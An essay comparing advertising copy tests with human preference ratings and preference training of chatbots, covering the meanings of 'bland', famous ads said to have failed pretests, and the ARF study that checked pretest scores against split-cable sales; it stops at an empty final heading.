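# Do preference tests make output bland? Advertising pretests and human ratings of chatbots

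## How ads and chatbots are tested on people, and what "bland" can mean

Advertisers have shown commercials to samples of consumers before paying for airtime since at least the 1950s. This is called pretesting or copy testing, and it is a cheap way to find out which ad is worth an expensive media budget. Companies that build chatbots now do something similar. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, or how good a single answer is, and use these judgments to compare and train models.

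Critics of ad pretests and chatbot ratings argue that people who judge a piece of work for a few minutes approve whatever nobody minds, so the ads come out forgettable and the chatbots come out cautious and alike. Whether that is right depends a good deal on who does the judging, what they see, and how the testers combine their answers. It also depends on what "bland" means, since the word covers several properties that need not occur together.

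### What happens in a pretest

Pechmann and Andrews, in *Copy Test Methods to Pretest Advertisements*, describe four stages of testing an ad. The agency tries out ideas in focus groups, shows drafts or storyboards to more focus groups, pretests the finished or nearly finished ad, and tracks surveys and sales once the ad is running. The marketing trade body DMA (2025) advises companies to test scripts, rough animated versions and rough cuts too, before the ad is nearly finished.

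One American firm, ARSgroup, had run more than 40,000 pretests by the time Pechmann and Andrews described its method. It recruits 400 to 1,000 men and women in four cities, telling them it wants their opinion of a television pilot. When they arrive, they choose from lists of brands the one in each product category that they would most like to win in a raffle, which the firm then holds. They watch the programme, with the test ad placed among unrelated ones, and choose again from the same lists for a second raffle. The raw persuasion score is the percentage who choose the advertised brand after the programme minus the percentage who chose it before, so a brand that goes from 12% to 18% scores 6. The firm adjusts this score for the brand's market share, using a formula it does not disclose. Three days later, interviewers phone participants to find out what they remember. Because many participants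 take their prizes home, the method works for soup and detergent but not for cars.

People asked the same question twice in one sitting may change their answer simply because they have heard it before. Some pretests therefore compare viewers with people who never saw the ad. For the US government's youth anti-drug campaign, researchers recruited 600 schoolchildren per ad in shopping malls and showed the ad twice to half of them. The researchers recommended the ad for broadcast if it significantly strengthened an anti-drug belief or weakened the intention to use drugs, and advised against it if it had the opposite effect on either.

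The three main types of score measure recall, persuasion and liking. *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project*, by Haley and Baldinger, gives the questions that interviewers asked shoppers in a study for the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body. The shoppers watched a ten-minute programme with one break of three 30-second commercials, then answered questions for about half an hour. Some of the questions were about two other product categories, to disguise the one being studied.

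To test recall, the interviewer named a type of product and asked whether the viewer remembered a commercial for it and, if so, for which brand. More people will claim to remember an ad if they hear the brand's name first. The standard version in the 1950s and 1960s was day-after recall, which surveyed the audience a day after the broadcast. Marketing Dictionary's *Copy Testing* traces the later move towards measuring persuasion partly to the researcher Horace Schwerin, who pointed out that a buyer can remember a claim well and not care about it.

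Persuasion scores come either from a change in brand choice, as at ARSgroup, or from questions asked only after the ad, such as how likely viewers are to buy the brand or how they rate it on a scale from excellent to poor. To measure liking, Haley and Baldinger's interviewers offered five options, from "I liked it very much" to "I disliked it very much". Researchers can average the replies or report the "top box", the share of viewers who pick the best option, and the two methods can give different results. A viewer who hates an ad lowers its average more than one who merely likes it, but both affect the top-box figure equally because neither picked the best option.

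System1, a testing company, uses a newer variant of the liking question. Viewers choose a picture representing one of seven emotions (happiness, surprise, sadness, fear, disgust, anger or contempt) or a neutral option, and the company weights the replies to produce a rating from one to five stars. DMA's guide describes a laundry brand, OceanSaver, whose commercial with singing crabs scored 3.7 stars. OceanSaver added shots of the pack, cleaned up the sound and simplified the last frame, and the new version scored 4. Companies can therefore use a pretest to change an ad as well as to accept or reject it, and some critics of pretesting worry more about the changes.

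These numbers are hard to interpret alone, so testing firms compare them with a norm, the average score of earlier ads. According to *Ad testing*, Kantar's database contains 260,000 ads. *Average Ratings for Commercial Ads to Help Interpret Standard Pretesting Questions* reproduces a table of averages from the research firm Ipsos-ASI. Among women aged 18 to 65, 47% completely agree that the average finished 30-second commercial is attention-getting, and 33% that it is worth remembering. For rough versions, the figures are 35% and 22%. Comparing a rough cut with the norm for finished commercials therefore makes it look weaker than it is.

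An ad can also pass on one score and fail on another. The research firm G&R tested a rough AT&T commercial about giving Dad a new phone and found recall above average but persuasion well below the norm, apparently because viewers could not follow the story. To decide which score to trust, the advertiser needs experiments that show how well each one predicts sales.

### Voting on chatbots

The best-known test of chatbots on the public is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that university researchers opened in 2023. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, then votes for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad". Only after voting does the visitor learn the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose pairwise comparison over scores out of ten because a large, changing crowd will not share one grading standard.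 By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

Later votes on the site support them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked at 1.26 million votes between models that had not changed since their release. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People became harder to satisfy but kept preferring the same models. An advertising norm that pools many years of tests could presumably drift in the same way.

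To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also suits sports leagues. It gives every model a score *s*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For display, Arena multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, which doesn't change the predictions.

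People also rate chatbot answers one at a time instead of choosing between them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes one-to-five scales and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products, but notes that developers mostly train on comparisons.

### How preferences get into the model

Advertisers use pretests to choose or change a finished ad. Chatbot developers also use the same kind of judgement to make the product itself, which is the largest difference between the two cases.

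A chatbot starts out as a base model, which only predicts text. When Lambert gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with other politicians, executive orders and scraps of web page. Developers next train the model to imitate example answers, so that it learns to reply in the form of an answer. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training follows, and Lambert describes it as largely about style. In this stage, developers use pairs of responses, one better and one worse, instead of a single correct text to copy, and train the model towards the better kind and away from the worse.

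One of the two common ways to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula again, this time comparing responses instead of chatbots. The penalty for each pair is −log P(the preferred response wins), which is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response one point above the other and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The chatbot then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to score higher, usually with a second penalty for becoming too different from its original version.

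Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO also takes less computation because it needs no new answers from the chatbot during training.

Scoring responses with a reward model is harder than ranking chatbots on a leaderboard. Each chatbot on Arena had about 8,000 votes by early 2024. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that each response in reward-model data appears in only one comparison. A reward model can score a new response only by generalizing from features of the text, and some of those features, such as length or bullet points, may have been common in good answers in the data without making them good.

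The preferences used to train chatbots often don't come from people. In the training of Olmo 3, an open model, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 preference pairs from a rule of thumb and another 125,000 from a GPT model acting as an LLM judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a person. Developers who train models for reasoning or multi-step tasks, where a program can check the result, often skip preference training entirely, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). So preference training is a plausible cause of a chatbot's blandness, but not the only one.

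### Four things "bland" can mean

The first kind of blandness appears within a single answer, as hedging or vagueness. Hedging is wording that marks doubt or withholds commitment, such as "it may be" or "there are many views". Vagueness is the use of many general statements where a few specific ones would do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates vagueness with a question about the benefits of exercise. A specific answer begins "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk". The vague one is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being", which tells the reader almost nothing even though it contains no hedge. Hedging is sometimes accurate because the evidence is uncertain, so it makes sense to count hedging and vagueness separately.

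Text can also be typical, meaning close to what one would expect anybody to write. This too is a property of a single answer, but measuring it requires comparing the answer with a body of other text. A common method is to check how much probability a base model assigns to the answer. An answer can be specific and firmly worded and still be typical.

Low output diversity is different because it describes a set of answers rather than a single one. Suppose a chatbot writes a charming poem about the sea, then writes nearly the same poem for the next hundred people who ask. Each of them may be delighted, and the sameness shows only when someone compares many answers to the same prompt. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the answers concentrate on one or a few of the many good ones available. A voter who sees one answer from each model can't notice the repetition, so they have no reason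 to mark the answer down. Likewise, a consumer who watches one car commercial in a pretest can't tell that six rival brands are about to run something similar.

The last meaning is inoffensiveness, which is probably what most critics of advertising have in mind. Work is inoffensive if few people dislike it. A single ad or answer can be inoffensive, but measuring this takes many raters. Inoffensiveness is easy to confuse with dullness, which System1's *The Extraordinary Cost of Dull* defines as the share of viewers who feel nothing. For the average television ad, that share is 52% in Britain and 47% in the United States. When System1 sorted its American ads into quarters by this measure, neutral responses rose from 32% in the liveliest quarter to 62% in the dullest, while negative emotions stayed about level. System1 sells pretests and has an interest in the subject, but if the pattern holds,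 advertisers who play safe give viewers less pleasure without reducing their dislike.

### The counting rule

It is tempting to assume that a popular vote must favour the inoffensive option. A small example with three responses to one prompt shows why it need not. Suppose 45% of raters belong to one group and 55% to another, and that they would give these ratings out of ten:

| Response | Rating from the 45% | Rating from the 55% | Mean |
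|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 6.25 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 4.3 |

A is the safe response, which everybody finds passable. B has a higher mean because nearly half the raters love it, but it loses the vote to A by 55 to 45, so the majority has chosen the bland response. A majority can also choose a divisive response. C beats A by 55 to 45, although 45% of raters think C is terrible and its mean is far lower.

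Both results have the same cause. A vote records which response a person prefers, but not by how much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a drawback of pairwise data. Collecting finer judgements does not help if developers discard them later. Lambert describes an early project at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale and the training reduced it to a binary signal.

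C also beats B by 55 to 45. With equal numbers of votes on each pairing, Bradley-Terry scores follow total wins, so the ranking is C, A, B, the exact reverse of the order by mean rating. This ranking depends on how much the groups who like B and C overlap. If everyone who loves B also liked C, B would beat C by 90 to 10 and rank first, despite still losing to A. An advertiser who counted only nines and tens, the top box, would choose B in either case, while one who rejected any ad that many people disliked would be left with A. Whether preference testing produces safe work therefore depends partly on how responses are scored, and the answer can differ between an advertising pretest and a chatbot vote even if the people in both have identical tastes.

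### Two charges

Critics of preference testing tend to treat two separate claims as one. The first is that the test selects work that is bland in at least one of the senses above. The second is that the selected work then does worse on an outside criterion, meaning a result measured independently of the test. For an ad that result is usually sales, while for a chatbot it might be whether the answer was true or whether following it left the user better off.

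Either charge could be true without the other. A pretest might favor a dull commercial that sells more soap than a daring one, and people might vote for a flamboyant chatbot that gives bad advice. The second charge is much harder to check. Checking whether a test picked wrongly requires results for the losers as well as the winners, and an ad that fails its pretest normally runs only if somebody overrules the test.

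## Famous ads that failed their pretests

Advertising agencies like to tell stories about ads that failed a pretest, ran anyway and sold a lot of product. The standard text for the complaint behind these stories is *Testing to Destruction*, which the British market researcher Alan Hedges wrote in 1974 for the IPA, a trade body for agencies. Hedges wanted the industry to stop using the word "testing". In a passage that WARC quotes, he argued that nobody can test an ad's effectiveness in advance because that would take a machine that "we do not have, and cannot have".

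Hedges objected mainly that people in a pretest watch the whole commercial because they were asked to, and then answer detailed questions about it. At home, he wrote, much of advertising's effect comes from "repeated brief and inattentive exposures". Lumen Research's *47 years of the wrong type of ad research* retells his portrait of a housewife's week, in which she thinks about floor polish only now and then and ends up not buying the new brand. Hedges favoured research, but he thought it helped most before anyone had an idea for an ad, when the agency was still trying to understand the buyers.

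This argument, that pretests can't predict sales, applies to dull ads as much as daring ones. The charge that pretests make ads bland comes mostly from creatives, the writers and art directors at agencies. The agency Wieden+Kennedy was famous for refusing to pretest, and Yakob, an advertising columnist, quotes its explanation: "Someone likes red, another blue, so you get beige." That describes revising an ad better than choosing between ads. If viewers choose between a red ad and a blue one, the winner is red or blue, and beige appears only when somebody changes the ad to please both groups. The copywriter Luke Sullivan objects more narrowly to research that decides how to say something, as opposed to what to say. Ken Segall, the creative director behind Apple's "Think Different" campaign, wrote on his blog that ad scoring is why big companies "begin to churn out drivel" (reported in Fortune,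 2014).

Researchers tend to reply that the creatives are out of date. Burden says in *Case study* that creatives' views often rest on industry myths or on one bad experience many years ago. David Ogilvy, one of the most celebrated creatives and a former researcher, told advertisers never to stop testing and credited research with saving him from "horrendous mistakes".

### Apple's "1984"

The best-documented story is about the commercial that introduced the Macintosh computer. A woman runs through rows of blank-faced men and throws a hammer through a screen showing a dictator's speech. Only the closing lines mention the product. Fred Goldberg, who managed the Apple account at the agency Chiat/Day, described the pretest in Business Insider's *Apple's '1984' Super Bowl commercial was the 'worst ever tested'* (2019). The agency tested the ad in cinemas in Philadelphia and Los Angeles in December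 1983. It scored 5, against a norm of about 29 for business commercials, the worst result the testing firm had seen in a decade or more.

Goldberg is the only source for these numbers, and accounts differ about what they measured. *Apple 1984 Super Bowl ad woman*, an anniversary article that draws on Goldberg's book, identifies the firm as ASI Market Research and the measure as a 43-point scale of how well an ad would persuade people to buy. 9to5Mac (2019) describes the measure as a net change in how viewers rated the brand. Both are persuasion scores, and the ad seems unlikely to have done well on either, because it told viewers almost nothing about a computer they could not yet buy. Some viewers also disliked the ad. Steve Hayden, who wrote it, recalled participants saying it reminded them of concentration camps.

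Goldberg put the test result in a file drawer, and Apple never saw it. Apple's board came closer to killing the ad. The board hated it, and Apple told the agency to sell the airtime it had bought for the Super Bowl. According to Goldberg, the agency stalled and sold only the shorter slots. Branding Strategy Insider's *Great Moments In Advertising* says the agency's head, Jay Chiat, quietly told his media director to sell only the 30-second slot, which left Apple with a minute to fill.

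Customers bought $155 million worth of Macintoshes in the next three months. It is unclear how much of that the ad caused, since the Macintosh was a new kind of computer, the launch attracted a lot of press coverage, and news programmes replayed the commercial for free. Gale's *Iconic Apple Commercial Debuts, December 31, 1983* calls it a mistake to assume that the ad was a triumph for Apple's business. One witness who was in a position to know provides decent evidence that "1984" scored badly, but the evidence that the score was wrong about sales is weaker.

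### Cadbury's "Gorilla"

In 2007 Cadbury advertised its Dairy Milk chocolate in Britain with a 90-second ad in which a gorilla drums to Phil Collins's "In the Air Tonight". The ad contained no chocolate. Many people in advertising now believe it failed its pretest, and a slide in Ogilvy's *Conversations That Matter* (2021) presents it that way. Under the heading "Market Research Sees No Potential", the slide compares the ad with British norms on how easy it was to understand, how relevant and persuasive viewers found it, and how much it told them about the brand. The slide doesn't include the tester's name or a date, and it comes from Neuro-Insight, which sells a rival method based on brain activity. A quotation from Phil Rumbol, Cadbury's marketing director, appears beside the chart: "I was basically told: 'You are never showing this ad'". Rumbol doesn't say who told him, and it may have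 been a superior at Cadbury rather than a researcher.

Rumbol's colleague Lee Rolston gave a different account much closer to the event. He told D&AD (2008), which had given the ad a creative award, that in pretests the ad "didn't make much sense" but produced the feeling Cadbury wanted and came through as "incredibly powerful". Both accounts could be true, since viewers who loved the gorilla might still have reported, accurately, that it told them nothing about chocolate. Whether the ad failed would then depend on which score Cadbury treated as decisive.

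Research may even have helped to get "Gorilla" on air. Chris Willingham, who handled the account at the agency Fallon, said it took "an awful lot of research to convince everyone". The ad was ready in April and could have run in May, but Cadbury held it until August while the team researched it further. There were four rounds of research altogether. The results were probably not uniformly bad, since bad results alone would be unlikely to convince anyone.

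Some testing companies conclude that persuasion and message scores are the wrong measures. Wood's *Let's get emotional about ads* describes an experiment by BrainJuicer (now System1) on 18 British television ads whose business results the advertisers had reported to the IPA. The nine that scored best on the traditional measures had smaller business effects than the nine that scored worst, while the nine most emotional ads did better than the nine least emotional. That fits the idea that "Gorilla" failed only the old measures. But 18 ads is a small sample, BrainJuicer sells the emotional test, and it tested the ads after they had run, so the sample could not include any ad that a pretest had stopped.

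The sales figures for "Gorilla" vary even more than the accounts of the test:

- Rolston, the client, put the short-term rise at about 9%.
- IPA's *Cadbury's Dairy Milk*, a summary of the agency's own case, has the value of sales up 5% on the year before in the month of the ad, after a 7% decline earlier in the year.
- The advertising researcher Robert Heath, writing in The Conversation, gives 10% across Cadbury's entire range.
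- SmartCompany reported figures from the research company TNS that showed Dairy Milk growing by less than 2% while its rival Galaxy grew by 12%. Foster (2008), in *Dairy Milk gets the gorilla, but Galaxy gets the growth*, cited similar numbers as a sign that people could remember an ad well without buying more of the product.

The first two come from people with a stake in the ad's success, but they are also the closest to the data. The figures probably cover different periods, so they may not contradict each other.

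Comparing sales to the year before has another problem, because Cadbury recalled chocolate over salmonella contamination in June 2006. Sales in early 2007 are compared with months before the recall, and sales in August with a month soon after it, so some of the swing from decline to growth would probably have appeared without the ad. Sharp, in *Cadbury Gorilla Advertising Gets It Right*, also thinks the brand was already recovering, and that the ad did little for sales because few people think of gorillas when they might buy chocolate.

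### Stella Artois's "Reassuringly Expensive"

Stella Artois sold lager in Britain for more than 20 years under the slogan "Reassuringly Expensive". Tapestry Research claims that a 1980s television ad for the brand did poorly in a traditional pretest and that the research report raised concerns about recall and comprehension. Tapestry doesn't give the score, the norm or the tester's name, or explain why the brewer ran the ad anyway. It tells the story on a page selling its own test of emotional response.

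The brand's success is much better documented. The Brandgym, a consultancy, credits the campaign with a key role in quadrupling the business over two decades. According to IPA's *Stella Artois*, the beer rose from the 23rd largest grocery brand in Britain in 1997 to the fifth largest in 1999. It also reports an estimate, based on a statistical model, that £21.1 million of advertising between 1995 and 1999 generated £242.76 million of revenue. The same summary says the growth was largely due to "massive distribution gains", meaning that many more places stocked the beer. These results also come a decade or so after the ad that supposedly tested badly, so they can't show that a pretest misjudged it.

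### Would viewers have warmed to them?

A common explanation for such cases is that people like what they already know. For *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. The participants then guessed how favourable a word's meaning was, or how much they would like the man in the photograph. The more often they had seen something, the higher they tended to rate it, and the first few showings made the most difference. Ads seem to work similarly. In two studies announced by the University of Sussex (2001), Alastair Goode found that people preferred products whose ads they had seen before.

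A pretest might show viewers a conventional car commercial and a very odd one, once each. The conventional one resembles dozens they have already seen, so it has already had most of its benefit from familiarity, while the odd one has had none. The gap between their scores should shrink after a few weeks on air, so a pretest with a single showing underrates the odd ad.

A later retest of "1984" seems to support this. Ace Metrix (2014), the firm whose scores Segall was attacking, showed the ad to a new sample. People who said they had seen it when it first aired gave it 711, and people who had never seen it gave it 541, which was below the norm for Apple's ads and for ads in general. The low score from new viewers makes Goldberg's story more believable. The difference between the groups is harder to interpret, because people who remember a commercial for 30 years probably enjoyed it in the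 first place.

I'd expect familiarity to explain some of the handicap but not the successes.

Zajonc's results could explain why an odd ad would catch up with a conventional one, but not why it would overtake it. They also concern liking, whereas "1984" failed on persuasion and the Stella ad reportedly failed on recall and comprehension. Apple also barely repeated "1984" on television, so if the ad sold computers in its first weeks, it did so with little repetition beyond the news replays.

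### The ads that never ran

Longer lists of these ads circulate, usually with less detail. Think with Google mentions "Gorilla" alongside campaigns for Domino's, Chipotle, Canal+ and Tata Tea, and adds that some of them "are said to have failed in pre-testing", without saying which.

Even a carefully checked list could not show how often pretests go wrong. Suppose advertisers pretest 1,000 ads, and suppose somebody knew how each would do if it ran. The numbers here are invented:

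| | Would succeed | Would flop |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the pretest | 300 | 300 |
| Fails the pretest | 40 | 360 |

Suppose a pretest is useful: half of the ads that pass would succeed, compared with a tenth of those that fail. Advertisers run every ad that passes, and they also run 40 of the 400 that fail. If a tenth of those 40 succeed, the industry gets four famous success stories and 36 flops that few people retell.

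If the bottom row were 200 and 200 instead, an ad would have an even chance of success whether it passed or failed, so the test would be worthless. If advertisers overruled the test for only eight ads and half of those succeeded, the industry would again have four famous stories. Both cases produce the same stories, but the share of rejected ads that would have succeeded is 10% in the first and 50% in the second. The four successes prove only that the test sometimes rejects a good ad, as any imperfect test does.

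Counting the flops among ads that ran despite failing their pretests would help, but advertisers don't choose at random which tests to ignore. Steve Jobs loved "1984" from the storyboard onwards, and Willingham said that Rolston and Rumbol risked their jobs for "Gorilla". People who fight that hard for an ad may be unusually good judges of it, or may put more money behind it, so the ads they run could easily do better than the ones they drop would have done.

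The stories are also poor evidence that pretests favour bland work. Few people would retell the story of a conventional soap commercial that failed its pretest and then sold a lot of soap, so the famous cases would be strange and striking ads even if pretests rejected strange and ordinary ads equally often.

Defenders of pretesting have a similar gap in their evidence. Ritson (2009), in *Pre-Testing Versus Marketing Instinct*, complains that people who cite great untested campaigns forget the billions wasted on bad ads that a pretest could have caught. That may well be right, but it assumes the pretest would have caught them. Ritson also reports a study by Tim Ambler and Scott Goldstein in which 60% of the marketing directors interviewed used quantitative copy tests, and many clients set scores an ad had to reach. A company that enforces a minimum score never runs the ads that fail, so it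 can't learn from its own sales records how many of them it should have run.

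## The American experiment that checked pretest scores against sales

A split-cable test can provide sales figures for ads that a pretest would reject. A research company sends one commercial to some households by cable and a different one to a matched group, then records what both groups buy. If one group buys noticeably more of the brand over the next year, the commercial is the likely reason.

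The Advertising Research Foundation used such tests to check pretests in its Copy Research Validity Project and reported the results in 1990. *1990s to Present*, an industry history, calls it the only study to test the major pretest methods independently against sales. All of its results come from five pairs of commercials, which is a very small sample.

### How the project worked

The foundation first tried the cheaper option of collecting old test results. A committee spent three years asking advertisers for them and got very few usable cases, according to Haley and Baldinger. An experiment covering every variety of pretest would have needed 6,480 cells and cost about $2 billion. The committee settled for six methods but failed to raise the $750,000 it wanted for them. The project went ahead because commercial testing firms agreed to run three of the six at their own expense. In return,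 the foundation kept the firms' names secret, and the firms promised not to promote their results.

The committee also saved money by pretesting only commercials that already had sales results. It looked for pairs of commercials for the same brand that had produced significantly different sales in a split-cable test, then pretested them on people who had not seen them. To qualify, both commercials had to be new, the brand had to do little print advertising in the test areas, and there had to be at least six months of sales data. By 1989 only five pairs had qualified. All ten commercials were for established brands of food or health and beauty products, and the better seller in each pair beat the other by between 8% and 41%.

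In three of the six methods, called "off-air", shoppers watched the commercial in a short programme. Interviewers asked about brands before and after the programme in one version and only afterwards in another. In the third, they showed the commercial again before asking most of the questions. The other three methods were "on-air", and the testing firms ran them using their normal procedures. Each method used 400 to 500 people for each pair, which makes 12,000 to 15,000 interviews altogether.

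### Which scores picked the better seller

Haley and Baldinger counted successes in two ways. The simpler count is how often the better-selling commercial got the higher score, by any margin, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. They note that many companies use pretests this way, partly for political reasons, since a brand manager who runs the lower-scoring commercial and then sees sales fall will have to explain the choice. The stricter count includes only the cases where the better seller's lead in score was statistically significant at the 80% level. They put the chance rate for this count at 20%.

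| What viewers were asked | Better seller scored higher | Significantly higher |
|---|---|---|
| "One of the best I've seen recently" | 93% | 40% |
| How much they liked the ad (average) | 87% | 60% |
| Which brand was advertised, given only the product category | 87% | 47% |
| "Told me something new about the product" | 87% | 40% |
| Overall rating of the brand (average) | 84% | 37% |
| "Boring" (reversed) | 73% | 20% |
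| "Doesn't give any facts, just creates an image" (reversed) | 60% | 47% |
| "In poor taste" (reversed) | 60% | 33% |
| "Insults the intelligence" (reversed) | 53% | 40% |

Except for the brand rating, which more methods included, each of these percentages comes from 15 comparisons, with five pairs in each of the three off-air methods. So 87% means 13 out of 15, and 93% means 14.

Three measures of what viewers expected to buy, taken only after the commercial, identified the better seller between 35% and 47% of the time, which is worse than chance. Van Pelt, an executive at the testing firm Gallup & Robinson, suggested that asking viewers whether they liked a commercial may be a gentler way to measure persuasion, because they don't have to commit to a purchase.

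Recall worked only when interviewers gave few hints. The better seller scored significantly higher on recall 47% of the time when the product category was the only cue, but 18% when interviewers named the brand. Choosing between averages and top-box scores can reverse a ranking in theory, but it made almost no difference here. Averages were right 69% of the time and top-box scores 67%.

### Boring commercials and offensive ones

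The "boring" and "poor taste" questions are the closest the project came to testing blandness. Viewers said how much they agreed with each description, and Haley and Baldinger reversed the scores, so a high score meant a less boring or less offensive commercial.

The less boring commercial sold better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, but its lead was significant in only three, which is no better than chance. In at least one of the off-air methods, the average "boring" score correctly predicted the better seller in all five pairs. Multiplying the brand rating by the "not boring" score gave the right prediction in 14 of 15 comparisons, but multiplying it by liking or recall worked equally well. This is weak evidence that boring ads sell less, and a pretest with a question about boredom would have steered advertisers away from them.

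Choosing the less offensive commercial would have picked the better seller in only nine of 15 comparisons, one or two more than expected from guessing. Its lead was significant in five. An advertiser would therefore have learned little about sales from knowing which ad fewer people objected to.

Haley and Baldinger also ran a factor analysis to find which answers rise and fall together. "Boring" tended to fall as liking, enjoyment and "one of the best" rose, so a pretest that scores liking also penalizes commercials that viewers find boring. "In poor taste" tended to rise with "doesn't give any facts" and "insults the intelligence", and to fall as "I learned a lot" rose. Viewers who complained about taste may have been reacting to a lack of useful information, at least in these ten commercials.

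Liking scores seem to measure more than inoffensiveness. Haley and Baldinger found that likable commercials were as likely to be informative as entertaining. They also cite the researcher Alex Biel, who divided likability into ingenuity, meaningfulness, energy, warmth and "rubs the wrong way", only the last of which is about giving offence. Van Pelt similarly found that the adjectives associated with liking generally had more to do with information than with entertainment.

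However, the project did not ask viewers whether a commercial resembled other commercials. A shopper can be interested in an ad that an art director would call a cliché, so the project provides some evidence about ads that viewers find dull but very little about ads that are merely typical.

### How much five pairs can prove

Guessing would pick the better seller in all five pairs once in 32 attempts, on average. The project examined 35 measures, so about one would get a perfect score by luck in any one method. Eight measures had a perfect score in at least one off-air method, which is more than the three or so expected from luck across three methods, but the eight were not independent. Scores for liking and persuasion had a correlation of 0.87, so if one measure got a perfect score by luck, the other probably would too.

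Testing the same pairs by several methods also makes the sample look larger than it is. If the 15 comparisons were separate trials, the chance of getting 13 or more right by guessing would be about 0.4%. If retesting a pair only repeated the first result, 13 out of 15 would be closer to four out of five, and the chance of guessing at least four out of five correctly is 19%. The real probability lies between these, since the correlations between the off-air methods ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Liking probably did predict sales for these brands, but the results don't justify claiming 87% accuracy for advertising in general.

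The committee's choice of pairs also makes pretests look more useful. It left out pairs with no significant difference in sales, and some with a significant difference of only one or two percentage points. Haley and Baldinger thought that cases where pretest scores differ but sales do not were the more likely kind. An advertiser comparing two commercials doesn't know in advance whether their sales will differ. The project measured how often pretests pick the commercial that sells more, but it can't show how often they favor one commercial when there is no difference in sales.

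The five pairs also could not include anything like Apple's "1984". An advertiser had to think both commercials good enough for a long and expensive sales test, and many advertisers would already have dropped an ad that scored disastrously. The project therefore did not test the rejected ads, which are the ones critics of pretesting mostly care about.

The testing firms' own on-air methods did worse than the off-air ones in almost every respect. Haley and Baldinger warned against concluding much from this. The off-air interviews took place near the towns that had supplied the sales data, while the on-air firms used their usual spread of cities, and the same commercial can score differently in different places. Still, the best results in the table came from methods built for the project, not from the services the firms sold.

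Recall, persuasion and liking all predicted sales better after one showing than after two. This doesn't support the view that a second showing makes a pretest fairer to odd ads, which may need repetition before people warm to them. But two showings in one sitting are very different from several weeks on air, and nobody had chosen these commercials for being odd.

### The dispute over liking

Haley and Baldinger concluded that pretesting works and that the industry should pay more attention to liking. They did not recommend using liking alone, and they said five pairs were too few to reject any measure. Rossiter and Eagleson (1994), in *Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project*, reanalysed the results and disagreed. They kept only measures that were right at least 90% of the time and significantly better than chance. Most measures failed, and about half of those that passed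 did not measure liking. They thought later tests also made liking look unreliable, and that the change in persuasion from before the ad to after it was a better candidate.

A measure that gets three pairs out of five right might be worthless or might be right 80% of the time in the long run, so the project can't show that such a measure is useless. But a company deciding whether to buy a test needs some reason to think it works, and the project didn't provide one for most of the 35 measures. Evidence for before-and-after persuasion has to come mainly from outside the project, because only one of the off-air methods measured it.

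Much of that evidence comes from people who sell the tests. In *Characteristics of an "Ideal Metric" and Practices*, Kuse (2010) makes the case for ARSgroup's raffle test, reporting that its score agreed with split-cable results 91% of the time. Kuse also reports that recall was right in 12 of 20 experiments that varied the amount of advertising, but in only two of seven that compared different ads. The foundation's project also compared different ads, and recall was right for about four of its five pairs. Across both sets, recall was right in about six of 12 comparisons, although the two sets did not measure it in quite the same way.

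Kuse also provides data on commercials that ARSgroup tested twice. Overall, the two scores differed by no more than one would expect from random sampling, but a single score still depends a fair amount on luck. The widest gap among 85 American and Canadian retests was for a commercial that scored 7.6 the first time and 0.8 the second. If a company requires a minimum score, some of its commercials will pass or fail because of who happened to turn up that day.

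Higher sales for well-liked commercials don't prove that liking an ad makes people buy, because the viewers who enjoy the ad and the viewers who buy the product could be different people. Bergkvist and Rossiter (2005), in *Does ad likability in copy testing predict the ad's campaign performance?*, therefore followed individuals. They pretested four ads for different types of product, ran them in a simulated campaign, and then measured people's opinions of the brands again. In the pretest, people who liked an ad more also responded better to its brand, and this held for all four ads. After the campaign, their pretest liking no longer predicted how they responded to the brand.

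Their result suggests that some of the apparent effect of liking an ad comes from asking about the ad and the brand in the same sitting. Someone who has just enjoyed a commercial will probably rate the product more generously for the next few minutes. However, the study measured opinions of brands, not sales, and a simulated campaign may miss other ways liking could help. Biel suggested, for instance, that viewers are more willing to watch a commercial they like when it comes on again.

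Data from real campaigns are mixed. Brasini, Freo and Tassinari (2008), in *An analysis of the role of liking on the memorial response*, used a year of weekly surveys on brands of small cars, deodorants and shampoos to test whether knowing how much people liked a brand's ads improved forecasts of how many would later remember the brand or its advertising. It improved the forecast in 34% of their statistical models for deodorants, 22% for cars and 16% for shampoos, at a threshold that chance alone would pass in 10% of cases. Greater liking led to better memory for cars, but for deodorants and shampoos the later effect was usually zero and sometimes negative. An advertiser who wants to be remembered could reasonably give liking more weight for a car than for a shampoo.

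### A much larger set of sales tests

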